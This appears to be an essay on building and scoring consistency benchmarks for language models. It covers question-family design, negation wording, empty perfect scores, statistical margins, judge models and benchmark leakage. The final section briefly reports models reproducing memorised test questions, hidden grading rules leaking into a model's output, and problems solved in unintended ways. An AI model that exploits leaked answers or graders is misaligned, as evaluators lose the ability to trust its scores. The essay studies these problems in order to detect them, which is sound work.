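Models have become much better at recalling facts in reverse. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a question as reversed if its answer came first in the original text, and looked only at facts that a model could complete when shown the preceding passage. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Extended reasoning reduced the gap from 9 points to 2.

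GPT-4's 46-point gap came from different and probably harder questions, so comparing the two studies doesn't show the size of the improvement. Within the newer study, though, reasoning has a clear effect, and a suite should report results with and without it.

Calderon and colleagues also asked the questions in multiple-choice form. In that form, the reversed questions were easier than the forward ones for nine of the models and about equally hard for the other four. The models had evidently stored the link and could select the answer but not produce it. A suite that used only multiple-choice questions would therefore miss the reversal problem.

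Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, found a similar split in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models struggled to name a child when given the parent, so Seo and Lim gave them 64 possible names for each parent. They scored each name by how strongly the model predicted the right parent after "[child]'s parent is". With randomly chosen alternatives, the highest-scoring name was a true child 87.9% of the time. Scoring the same names in the direction of the question, from parent to child, reached 74.6% at best.

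Which direction works better also depends on who is famous. Seo and Lim's main facts concern well-known children, and the opposite direction worked better when they used facts about well-known parents. A test that always goes from an obscure parent to a famous child mixes the effect of direction with the effect of fame. Including equal numbers of facts about famous parents and famous children separates the two effects.

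*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two names in "A is B" does not always give a valid statement. Reversing "a whale is a mammal", for example, gives the false statement "a mammal is a whale". The reversed question may also have more answers than the original, since a person has one birth mother but she may have several children. Seo and Lim accept any of the mother's children as correct. A fixed suite should either do the same or use relations that pair each item with exactly one other, such as countries and their capitals.

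## Writing the questions and checking that they are valid

Faulty questions explain part of several results described so far. For example, Ghosh and colleagues' "negations" could both be false, and Poddar and colleagues' labels produced most of the gap they found for one small model. Writers can avoid many of these faults by building every family in the same order:

1. Choose the relation and write down its rule, such as "exactly one yes", before writing any questions.
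2. Write a base question with a single answer that either follows from the prompt or won't change over time. Include any units, dates and places it needs.
3. Make each variant by changing one thing. If a variant is both reworded and negated, a failure doesn't show which change caused it.
4. Add a control that changes the wording but not the logic.
5. Fix the answer options and their order.
6. Have at least two people answer every question without seeing the labels, and ask them separately whether the rule holds. Rewrite or drop any question they disagree on.

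Here is a family built this way, with the options "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined":

| Version | Wording | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | "Every parcel over 20 kg needs a signature. This parcel weighs 25 kg. Does it need a signature?" | yes |
| Surface control | First sentence becomes "A signature is necessary for every parcel over 20 kg." | yes |
| Denial | Question becomes "Is it false that this parcel needs a signature?" | no |
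| Contrapositive | First sentence becomes "Every parcel that needs no signature weighs 20 kg or less." | yes |
| New premise | Second sentence becomes "This parcel weighs 15 kg." | cannot be determined |

Writers are most likely to mislabel the last row, by marking it "No". The rule doesn't cover lighter parcels, which might need a signature for some other reason.

A good control is about as long and as odd as the logical variants. CRTBench's "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" is much odder than its control, "Is the ground made wet?", so its oddness may cause some of the extra failures. "Is it indeed the case that the ground is in fact wet?" would be a closer match.

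A suite also needs about as many "no" answers as "yes" answers. Thomas and Thomas started with 50 true theorems and made a false version of each with one small edit, such as dropping a condition. They recorded a counterexample to each false version for reviewers to check.

The human check takes the most effort because people also find equivalence hard to judge. When two annotators reviewed 30 items for Thomas and Thomas, their agreement was only 0.47, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

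### How a bad question looks like a bad model

Suppose 3% of the variants in a suite are faulty, and a model's answer to each of them counts as a failure. If the model also fails 5% of the sound variants, the faulty ones cause 38% of its recorded failures. If it fails only 1% of the sound variants, they cause 76%. A suite that was good enough for weak models may therefore be too unreliable for strong ones. Faulty variants distort family consistency even more, because with four variants per family, about 11% of families would contain at least one, and even a perfect model would score only 89%.

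Rewording often changes the meaning in ways that are easy to miss. Thomas and Thomas had GPT-4o reword mathematical theorems, and found these errors among others:

- "If a number divides two numbers, it divides their sum" became "a number divides the sum of two numbers exactly when it divides each". The new version is false, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1.
- A theorem about which numbers zero divides became one about numbers "divided by zero", which is undefined.
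- A theorem about the square of an absolute value lost the condition that made it true. Claude rejected the new version because it fails for complex numbers.

The first kind of error affected seven of the 15 rewordings that changed a connective, such as "if" or "exactly when". Removing those seven cut the models' failure rate on such rewordings from 22% to about 11%, so about half of the apparent weakness came from faulty questions.

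Negative labels, such as "contradiction" in Li and colleagues' test, can also cause problems. Writers can often avoid them by phrasing the base question positively. For example, "Does the water contain lead?" has a simpler denial than "Is the water free of lead?"

### Negative questions that invite agreement

Taken literally, "Is it not correct that the shop is open?" means "Is it incorrect that the shop is open?", but many people would hear it as a request to confirm that the shop is open. A model that answers "yes" may be giving that confirmation, and a literal answer key would then count a sensible answer as a contradiction.

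*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, from July 2026, describes a good way to separate this effect from difficulty with negation. The researchers tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might", and turned off extended reasoning where they could. They asked about valid and invalid inferences, each in a positive and a negative form:

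| Inference | "Is it true that ...?" | "Is it false that ...?" |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | yes | no |
| Invalid | no | yes |

A bias toward answering yes raises scores in two of these cells and lowers them in the other two, while difficulty with negation lowers scores in the right-hand column.

The researchers used five question forms. Average accuracy on the positive versions was similar for all five, at 68% to 71%. Among the negative versions, accuracy was highest for "Is it false that ...?", at 58%, and lowest for "Does it not follow that ...?", at 29%. To find out why, the researchers tested two wordings of the same negation. Average accuracy was 52.3% for questions about whether a conclusion was "incorrect" or "invalid", and 33.6% for questions about whether it was "not correct" or "not valid".

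The results for individual models are more revealing. The last column below shows how the answers in the second column would score if the question had contained no "not":

| Model | "Incorrect" or "invalid" | "Not correct" or "not valid" | Second column, ignoring "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 79.2% |
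| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 62.8% |

The first three models did about as well as before, or better, once "not" was ignored. Saying yes to everything would have scored about 27% in the second column, so they weren't just doing that. They seem to have followed the logic but treated the question as a request for agreement, so their low scores reflect the wording more than their reasoning.

This explanation doesn't cover every result. "Is it not probable that ...?" can also sound like a request for agreement, but average accuracy on it was 56.5%, close to that of the best negative form. Either way, the advice is to use "Is it false that ...?" for denials. A suite meant to measure pressure to agree should treat that pressure as a separate kind of variant. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues do this in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, using two strengths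 of agreement-seeking phrase.

The July 2026 study also checked whether disputed questions affected its results. Some of its "valid" inferences depend on contested theories of what "probably" means, so the researchers recalculated the results without the two most debatable patterns. The number of models that beat chance on both the questions whose answer was yes and those whose answer was no stayed at nine of 29.

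### Auditing CRTBench's printed examples

Gu and Chen reviewed every base question by hand and then checked the variants, but they didn't measure how often reviewers agreed. Their paper prints three complete families. All 15 labels in them are correct, but several variants don't make the change they are named after.

Two variants in the family that asks whether cats are mammals don't match their labels. The "contrapositive" is "If someone claimed cats are not mammals, would that claim be incorrect?", which is a paraphrase with two negatives. A real contrapositive would ask whether everything that isn't a mammal is also not a cat. The family comes from the nested-negation category, which supplies up to 50 of the benchmark's 290 contrapositives. The "passive" version asks whether the statement is "accurate", which isn't a change to the passive voice.

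In another family, the premises are that dogs are mammals and that a certain animal is a mammal, and the question is whether the animal is "necessarily a dog". The right answer is no. The "negation flip" should reverse that answer, but its wording is "Can we rule out that this animal is a dog?", and the right answer is again no. The two questions aren't negations of each other, because the answer to both is no when the premises leave open whether the animal is a dog. As a result, the right answer to all five questions in the family is no, so a model that always answers no gets a perfect score.

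The answer options in this family are also confusing. The label is "no" because the question is about what must be true, but "cannot be determined" is tempting because the facts leave open whether the animal is a dog. Questions about what must be true need only "yes" and "no", while questions about what is true, such as "Is this animal a dog?", also need "cannot be determined".

The contrapositive in the rain family is genuine, but it also changes the inference. In the base version, the model only has to apply the rule. In the contrapositive version, it has to reason backwards from the rain to the wet ground. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, make the same double change in an example about whether a bird called Tweety can fly. Four questions can separate the two effects:

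| Rule | "It is raining. Is the ground wet?" | "The ground is not wet. Is it raining?" |
|---|---|---|
| If it is raining, the ground is wet | yes, by applying the rule | no, by reasoning backwards |
| If the ground is not wet, it is not raining | yes, by reasoning backwards | no, by applying the rule |

A model that has trouble with the contrapositive wording will do worse on the whole second row, while one that has trouble reasoning backwards will do worse on the two cells that require it. GPT-5.4-mini's 72.4% on contrapositives could reflect either weakness, or both.

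The family consistency scores are still valid as counts of right answers if the other labels are as accurate as the printed ones. But these problems make the separate rates for each transformation a less reliable guide to what is hard for a model.

### When "all" assumes that some exist

In traditional logic, "All the boxes in the van are red" implies that at least one box in the van is red. This doesn't follow in modern logic, where the statement is true by default if the van contains no boxes. In an example Kurt Gödel gave students, published in *Logic Lectures* (2017), "every president born in South Bend is bald" and "no president born in South Bend is bald" are both true if no US president was born in South Bend.

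When GPT-5.4 was tested on CRTBench with high reasoning effort, 119 "Cannot be determined" answers counted as errors. Some of these answers may be defensible under modern logic, if some of the quantifier questions go from "all" to "some" without stating that the class has members.

*A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reason to take this idea seriously. It tested models on 24 forms of syllogism that are valid in traditional logic, nine of which are invalid in modern logic because they assume that something exists. GPT-5 rejected all nine every time, o3 almost always rejected them, and GPT-4o usually accepted them. Reasoning also moved some models towards the modern view. On English syllogisms about things that exist, Qwen3-8B agreed with modern logic 70% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it. GPT-5.4's "Cannot be determined" answers likewise appeared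 mostly when its reasoning effort was high. However, most models in Zang and colleagues' tests also moved towards the modern view when the prompt told them to consider whether the classes were empty, and CRTBench's prompt didn't include that instruction.

The distribution of the 119 answers fits the idea only in part:

| Version of the 50 quantifier families | "Cannot be determined" |
|---|---|
| Base | 24 |
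| Quantifier rewrite | 26 |
| Denial | 26 |
| Double negation | 38 |
| Contrapositive | 5 |

If existence were the only issue, the model should answer "Cannot be determined" about equally often for equivalent versions. It does for the first three, but in at least 14 families it gave that answer to the double negation and not to the base question, so the double negation itself must have caused some of these answers. The low count for contrapositives is also hard to explain unless those questions involve a different kind of conclusion.

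o4-mini's results count against the idea too. It failed only 11 families in the whole benchmark, so it must have given the expected answer to nearly all the quantifier questions. Either it reads "all" in the traditional way, or few of the questions depend on existence.

Gu and Chen promised to release the questions once their paper was accepted, but no public copy appears to exist, so this remains a hypothesis. Anyone with the questions could test it by adding a premise such as "There is at least one box in the van" and running them again. If the "Cannot be determined" answers mostly disappeared, the problem was in the original questions.

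New suites can avoid the issue by stating existence explicitly wherever an inference depends on it, as *Some Reflections on the Set-based and the Conditional-based Interpretations of Statements* (2014) recommends. "At least one" is also safer than "some", which in conversation often suggests "not all".

### Templates, people or models as writers

Templates give a writer the most control over the logic. In *LogiConBench* (2026), a program works out which statements can be true together before turning them into English, so nobody has to label the questions by hand. But templates produce stiff wording, and an error in one template affects every family built from it.

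Zhou and colleagues combine templates with a language model. They rewrite a logical formula using a rule that preserves its meaning, then have the model translate the result into English. In a sample of 360 contradictions detected this way, they found five false alarms, or 1.4%. The true rate may be higher, because GPT-5.4 screened the sample first and people checked only the 54 cases it flagged.

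A question can also be logically sound but strangely worded. One of Zhou and colleagues' rewrites adds "or five times five equals one" to a conclusion, which doesn't change whether the conclusion is true. Rewriting conclusions changed the models' answers 34% of the time, compared with 16% for changes to the premises. The odd wording may explain some of that difference.

Editing English directly is riskier. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that only 62% of 967 apparent failures were real when checked manually. Faulty rewrites were the most common cause of false alarms.

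Published error rates for hand-written question families are scarce. The closest figure is an estimate, cited by Thomas and Thomas, that at least 3.3% of the answer labels in ten major benchmarks are wrong. It does not measure how often questions treated as equivalent actually differ in meaning.

The available figures measure different things, so they don't rank the methods:

| Method | What was counted | Result |
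|---|---|---|
| Formula first, then translation by a model (Zhou and colleagues) | False alarms among detected contradictions | 1.4% |
| Direct edits to text (*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*) | False alarms among detected failures | 38% |
| GPT-4o changing connectives (Thomas and Thomas) | Wrong rewordings among 15 checked | 47% |
| GPT-4o-mini rewording medical questions (Alkaeed and colleagues) | Rewordings rejected by filters and reviewers | 12% |
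| Adding "not" to questions (Yoon and colleagues) | Draft pairs discarded | 17% |

A rejection rate shows only how many bad questions the filter caught. To estimate how many it missed, people need to check a random sample of the questions that passed.

Thomas and Thomas propose a low-effort filter that uses the models' own answers. It flags a rewording if most models answer the original correctly but the rewording incorrectly. They tried it with four models on MathCheck, a published maths benchmark, and it flagged 4 of 129 groups. Removing these dropped GPT-4o from second place to fourth, but neighbouring models were originally only one group apart, so small changes could easily reorder them.

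The filter misses faulty questions when models give the expected answers anyway. Thomas and Thomas found faults in four other MathCheck groups by reading 40 of them, and the filter had missed all four for this reason. The filter also can't distinguish a faulty question from one that most models find hard. People should review flagged questions before deleting any, because deleting them all would remove some of the most useful ones.

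The safest approach is to use each method where its errors are easiest to catch. Templates suit logic and probability questions, because a program can compute the labels. People should write the dependency questions, because working out the consequences of a change takes thought. Models can draft paraphrases, as long as people check every one that goes into the suite.

### A plan for 400 families

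About 385 families are enough to estimate an overall score to within 5 percentage points, assuming they are a random sample. Zhou and colleagues apply that minimum to each of their categories, but doing that for five types of test would require more than 1,900 families. A suite of 400 families is a reasonable compromise. With five questions per family, it would have about 2,000 questions, slightly more than the 1,904 in the benchmark from *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*.

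The table divides the same 400 families in three ways. The counts are suggestions, and a tester with a particular use in mind should change them.

| Division | Families | Reason for the count |
|---|---|---|
| **Test type** | | |
| Contradiction | 100 | These apply to almost any subject, and 100 families give a margin of about 8 points for a score near 75% |
| Logic | 120 | Three groups of 40: contraposition, implication and transitivity, and compound claims. Each group can reveal a gap of 20 to 30 points |
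| Probability | 60 | A number carries more information than a yes or no, so fewer families are necessary |
| Self-consistency | 40 | Each family needs repeated runs or several turns, which makes it the most expensive type |
| Dependency | 80 | In 40, an edit removes the only support for an answer. In the other 40, it leaves another support in place |
| **Domain** | | |
| Invented facts given in the prompt | 160 | Models can't have memorised them, and the right answers follow from the text |
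| General knowledge | 120 | These test what a model has stored, using facts that are easy to verify |
| One specialist field, such as medicine | 80 | An expert has to check every question |
| Forecasts and questions of value | 40 | With no answer key yet, these count only towards the agreement score |
| **Answer format** | | |
| Yes or no | 200 | The consistency rules are simplest, and scoring is reliable |
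| Yes, no or cannot be determined | 60 | Questions with a missing premise need the third option |
| Probability | 60 | This matches the number of probability families |
| Multiple choice | 40 | Half of these should repeat content from the short-answer families |
| Short answer | 40 | Models can sometimes recognise an answer that they fail to produce |

The margins are correct only if the families are independent. Forty contraposition families made from two templates give a tester little more information than two questions would, so each group needs at least ten different templates.

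Writers should also vary the domains and formats within each test type. If all the logic questions used invented facts and all the contradiction questions used general knowledge, a difference between the two scores could come from either the test type or the domain. Before writing all 400, writers can build five families of each type and run them on two or three models. Reading every failure in this pilot will often expose a faulty template while it is still easy to fix.

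## Scoring the results

Suppose three models each answer 100 families of questions. Every family has a claim, a paraphrase and a denial, and half of the claims are true. Erratic gets one question wrong in each of 30 families, with ten errors on claims, ten on paraphrases and ten on denials. Misinformed has the facts backwards in 30 families, so it gets all three questions wrong in each. Yes-only answers yes to every question.

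| Model | Average accuracy | Paraphrase matches claim | Denial opposes claim | Agreement score | Family consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 90% | 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Misinformed | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Yes-only | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Erratic is well ahead on accuracy, Misinformed is first on the agreement score, and the two have the same family consistency. Subtracting family consistency from the agreement score gives the share of families in which a model is consistent but wrong, which is 30% for Misinformed and zero for the others. The two models need different repairs. A majority vote within each family, after reversing the answer to the denial, would correct all of Erratic's errors but none of Misinformed's.

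Yes-only fails on denials, so it would rank above Erratic on a suite made only of paraphrases. Its accuracy also depends on how many of the claims are true. If all 100 had been true, it would have scored 67% on average and 100% on the base questions.

### Perfect scores that mean nothing

Yes-only's 100% on paraphrases is an empty pass, and real models have had empty passes in published tests. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, trained classifiers to decide whether two sentences mean the same. They then swapped the order of the sentences, or changed the punctuation of their labels, and checked whether the verdict stayed the same. On one dataset, a small model called Electra had perfect consistency on both checks because it classified every pair as "equivalent". It was the only one of the nine models with a perfect consistency score, and it was also the least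 accurate. Its accuracy of 68.4% was just the share of pairs that were equivalent.

A forecaster that always gives a probability of 50% passes the checks for negation, paraphrase and Bayes' rule that Fluri and colleagues used. It also passes seven of the ten checks in the suite by Paleka and colleagues. For example, its probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1, and it never rates a claim as more probable than its consequence. One of the three checks it fails is the product rule. Under that rule, the probability that two claims are both true should be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the forecaster gives 0.5. The checks on conditional probabilities were among those that correlated most strongly with real forecasting accuracy, at above 0.9.

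A model can pass even a suite with many linked rules by giving uninformative answers. Li and colleagues point out that a system could answer 1/3 to every question of the form "is the label X?" and 2/3 to every question asking whether the label is one of the other two. These answers satisfy every rule in their test but carry no information about any item.

Testers can fix this by reporting how informative and accurate the answers are alongside the consistency score. Answers are informative in this sense only if they vary from item to item. For probabilities, a tester can report the standard deviation of the answers to each kind of question, which is zero for both the 50% forecaster and the 1/3 system. For yes/no questions, the share of claims the model accepts shows how much the answers vary.

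Variation alone isn't enough, because a model could assign a label at random to each item and build coherent probabilities around it. Li and colleagues also checked how often the label given the highest probability was correct. It was correct for 63.8% of items with Jev and 56.3% with Qwen3.8-27B, compared with about 33% for guessing. For forecasts, the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters that scored worse than 0.25 from their comparison of consistency with accuracy.

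An easy precaution is to run constant answers through the scoring program before any real model's answers. If "always yes", "always no" or "always 50%" scores well on some part of the suite, readers need to know.

### How many errors are consistent

Current models make some errors like Misinformed's. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance exam questions and calculations from financial tables. It altered each question in up to ten ways and measured how consistent the answers were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sixty percent of the wrong answers had a consistency of at least 0.8.

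That figure should be compared with the share of all answers that were that consistent, which was about 90%. If consistency were unrelated to correctness, about 90% of the errors would have been consistent too. The counts in the paper give an error rate of 5.8% among consistent answers and 33.7% among the rest, so consistency clearly helps predict whether an answer is right. But keeping only the consistent answers would reduce the error rate only from 8.7% to 5.8%.

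Zhang and colleagues propose that testers disclose three figures for each kind of alteration:

- the error rate among answers that pass the consistency check
- the share of all errors that pass it
- the share of those passing errors in which the model gave the same wrong answer to every version, which was 77.7% in their test

All three require an answer key, though a small labelled sample is enough for a first estimate.

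### Margins of error

A score from one set of families would come out differently on another set of the same kind. For a share p of n independent families, the standard error and the 95% margin are:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

margin = 1.96 × standard error

GPT-5.4-mini had a family consistency of 60.3% on Gu and Chen's 350 families. The standard error is 2.6 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 5.1 points.

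The n in this formula must be the number of families, even when the score is an average over questions. Misinformed answered 300 questions, but its answers within each family were all right or all wrong, so they amount to 100 independent results. Treating the questions as independent gives its accuracy a standard error of 2.6 points, when the real one is 4.6. For Erratic, the same mistake slightly overstates the standard error, giving 1.7 points instead of 1.5, because its errors are spread across families more evenly than they would be by chance.

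Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that grouping questions by passage tripled the standard error on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34. DROP is a reading benchmark that asks many questions about each passage. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, grouping increased the standard error by only about 10%.

Resampling whole families handles all these cases without a special formula. A program draws 350 families at random, with replacement, from the 350 in the suite, keeps all the answers in each family together, and computes the score. After several thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the scores gives the interval. Li and colleagues did this 5,000 times with their items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) follows the same rule for paraphrases, and the software library *evalci* (2026) automates it. If many families come from one template,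 the program should resample templates instead.

These margins apply to claims about families like the ones in the suite. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates such claims from claims about the suite's fixed questions. The claim that GPT-5.4-mini failed 139 of these 350 families needs a margin for variation between runs, but not for the choice of families. The claim that it fails about 40% of families like these needs the full 5-point margin. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a fixed suite but not on the wider set of questions it represents.

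### Comparing two models

Suppose a developer updates a model, and its family consistency on a 350-family suite falls from 311 families to 297, a drop of 4 points. Sorting the families by both results shows where the drop comes from:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 283 | 28 |
| Old version wrong | 14 | 25 |

The update lost 28 families and gained 14. The other 308 had the same result both times, so they contribute nothing to the difference. The standard error of the change is:

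√(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² / n) / n = √(28 + 14 − 14² / 350) / 350 ≈ 1.8 points

With this standard error, the 95% interval for the drop runs from 0.4 to 7.6 points. Someone with only the two totals would have to treat the runs as separate samples, which at scores near 87% gives a standard error of about 2.5 points and an interval that includes zero. A sign test agrees with the paired result. If the versions were equally good, each of the 42 changed families would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

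With more models to compare, some differences will look real by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the usual 5% level. At least one pair seemed to differ in 19% of the simulations. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which reduced that rate to 4%. In real results for six small open models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed before the correction and three after it. Pairing made little difference in these results. The 4% result for the updated model would be significant if it were the only comparison in a report, but not if it were one of two, because the corrected threshold would be 2.5%.

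Averaging over repeated runs can make a comparison even more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that variation between a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions does. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models would have to differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing and 8 points with it. Pairing and averaging over many runs lowered this to between 2 and 4 points.

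Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 as a way to remove that variation with less computation. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. A single run then has a variance of 1/4 at both normal temperature and temperature 0. Averaging many runs at normal temperature brings the variance down towards 1/12, but repeating the run at temperature 0 doesn't change it. A suite that uses temperature 0 for reproducibility, as CRTBench does, therefore can't reduce its variance by averaging repeated runs.

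### Refusals, abstentions and unreadable replies

A reply with no usable yes or no can mean several different things, and a suite should fix its treatment of each before the first run:

| Reply | Accuracy and family consistency | Agreement score | Report separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cannot be determined", where the question offers it | Right or wrong, according to the key | Treat it as an answer | How often the model chose it and how often it was right |
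| Refusal | Wrong | Leave the family out | Number of refusals by test type |
| Unreadable reply | Ask once more, then wrong | Ask once more, then leave the family out | Number of unreadable replies and the cause |

"Cannot be determined" is a consistent answer to both a claim and its denial, so a model that gives it to every question gets a perfect agreement score. GPT-5.4 wrongly gave this answer 119 times on CRTBench. An agreement score would have missed some of these errors because they were in families where the model gave the same answer to every version.

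Leaving refusals out of the accuracy score rewards a model for refusing hard questions. A model that refuses 40 of 100 families and gets 57 of the other 60 right scores 95% on the families it answered and 57% on the whole suite. A report can give both figures, but it should give the 57% first. A refusal doesn't contradict anything, so the agreement score leaves out refused families, and the report should state how many were left out. A comparison of two models' agreement scores should leave out any family that either model refused.

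Replies that the scoring program can't read often result from a fault in the program, so a person should check them. They are rare in strict formats. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave five in CRTBench's 1,750 questions, and the other models gave none. But those five could have lowered its family consistency by up to 1.4 points if each was in a different family.

### When a model may grade

Most answers in a fixed suite need no judge, because a program can compare a yes, a number or a chosen option with the answer key. In the plan for 400 families, only the 40 short-answer families might need one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends judge models only for answers that a program can't verify (*Best Practice*, 2026). It also recommends giving the judge a detailed rubric and comparing its verdicts with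 human ones on a representative sample.

The choice of judge can affect the scores more than any other part of the test. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models rate 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average score, and disagreements over particular responses for another 16.7%. The wording of the judge's prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Adding more responses doesn't remove this error, because the same judges rate every response. Judges should disagree less on a consistency suite, because whether "NYC" and "New York" are the same answer is less debatable than whether a reply is safe. Having three judges score a sample of the answers would show whether they do.

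Small errors also multiply across a family. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of right answers, a perfect model's family consistency over five questions falls to about 86%. A human-graded sample helps here too, because it gives the judge's rates of accepting right and wrong answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such rates into the estimate of a score. In the simplest version:

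true share right = (share accepted − rate for wrong answers) / (rate for right answers − rate for wrong answers)

If a judge accepts 95% of right answers, 10% of wrong ones, and 80% of all answers, the true share of right answers is (0.80 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or about 82%. This formula corrects accuracy but not family consistency, which also depends on how the errors are distributed within families.

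The judge should see the reference answer. Zhang and colleagues cite research on finance questions by Krumdick and colleagues, in which judges without a reference answer agreed with human experts mainly on questions the judges could answer themselves. A simple grading method may also work best. RAND, a US research institute, found that grading with a single rubric worked better than more complicated methods, and in several cases matched or exceeded the accuracy of non-experts.

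### What human baselines show

Jang and colleagues gave five native speakers 30 examples each, along with the altered versions. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, people were right 77.3% of the time and the best model 90.7%. But when the two sentences were swapped, people gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time and that model 63.3%. Across the five English tasks, people were 92% to 100% consistent, even on the task where their accuracy was 59.3%.

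The result shows that the swap itself is harmless, so the changes in the models' answers were due to the models. It probably overstates how consistent people are, because the same person saw both versions and could remember the first, whereas a model has no record of the first when it is given the second. The models are also from 2021 or earlier.

People do much worse on probabilities, and in the election survey by Imannezhad and colleagues they were far less coherent than GPT-5. A model that beats people on one type of test may trail them on another, so a human baseline is useful only for the type of test it came from. The people should also answer variants of a question in separate sessions, far enough apart that they can't copy their earlier answers.

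### A one-page report

The top of the page should contain what another tester would need to repeat the run:

- the exact model version, its provider and the date
- the version of the suite and of the scoring code
- the full prompt, temperature, reasoning effort and readout
- the number of runs, and whether related questions went in one prompt or separate ones
- the number of refusals and unreadable replies
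- any judge model, with its rate of agreement with people

The results follow by test type. This example uses the 400-family plan with invented figures for an updated model. Each contradiction and logic family includes a denial, and "best constant" is the highest agreement score that a model could get by giving the same answer to everything:

| Test type | Families | Accuracy | Agreement score | Best constant | Family consistency | Lost / gained since last version |
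|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 100 | 96% | 91% | 0% | 88% ± 6 | 4 / 12 |
| Logic | 120 | 93% | 80% | 0% | 77% ± 8 | 19 / 5 |
| Self-consistency | 40 | 90% | 85% | 100% | 80% ± 12 | 3 / 4 |
| Dependency | 80 | 91% | 74% | 50% | 70% ± 10 | 5 / 13 |

The results should report the 60 probability families on a separate line, such as "average distance from coherence 0.04, noise floor 0.01, Brier score 0.16 (0.25 for always answering 50%)". They should also include a chance-corrected logic score for each rule.

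A model that always answers yes scores 100% on self-consistency because its answers never conflict. The 85% in that row therefore means little without the accuracy beside it.

Adding up the four rows hides a 12-point fall in logic, the only one of the four changes that remains significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The total family consistency is 79%, compared with 78% for the previous version, which suggests that the update did nothing. GPT-5.4's unchanged total on CRTBench hid offsetting changes of the same kind. If a report gives a total, it should print it below the rows, with the number of families of each type included.

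Testers should also publish the result for every question. With only the totals, nobody else can tell which families of questions a later model newly passes or fails.

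## Keeping the suite usable as models change

Publishing every question and answer lets other people check a score, but the questions may then end up in the next model's training data. Scores from different years are comparable only if the questions stay the same, but the longer they do, the more likely they are to leak or become too easy. Models may also detect that the questions are a test. The practical compromise is to keep part of the suite fixed and replace the rest on a schedule.

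### Leaks into training data

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) gives unusually direct evidence of leaks. The researchers gave four openly available base models a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers, none of which were in the prompt. It even reproduced a typing error. Over many such runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

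Counting every reproduced question as wrong cut ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of the four models. That probably overcorrects, because a model might have been able to solve a question without having memorised it. When Anthropic corrected its published results for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a web research test, it found 11 problems the model had solved in unintended ways. After Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight.

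Scoring rules can leak, just as questions can. In the same November study, hidden grading rules appeared in Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output while it solved nine of 63 computer tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. A maintainer should therefore protect the answer key and scoring code as well as the questions.

Filtering exact copies of test problems out of training data doesn't prevent contamination. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of Olmo 3's public training data for passages that pose a test problem in different words. The search found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these passages.

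When Olmo 3 was trained on half of the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half it had not seen. This limits what researchers can learn from testing a model on a secret set of similar questions.

### Questions that become too easy

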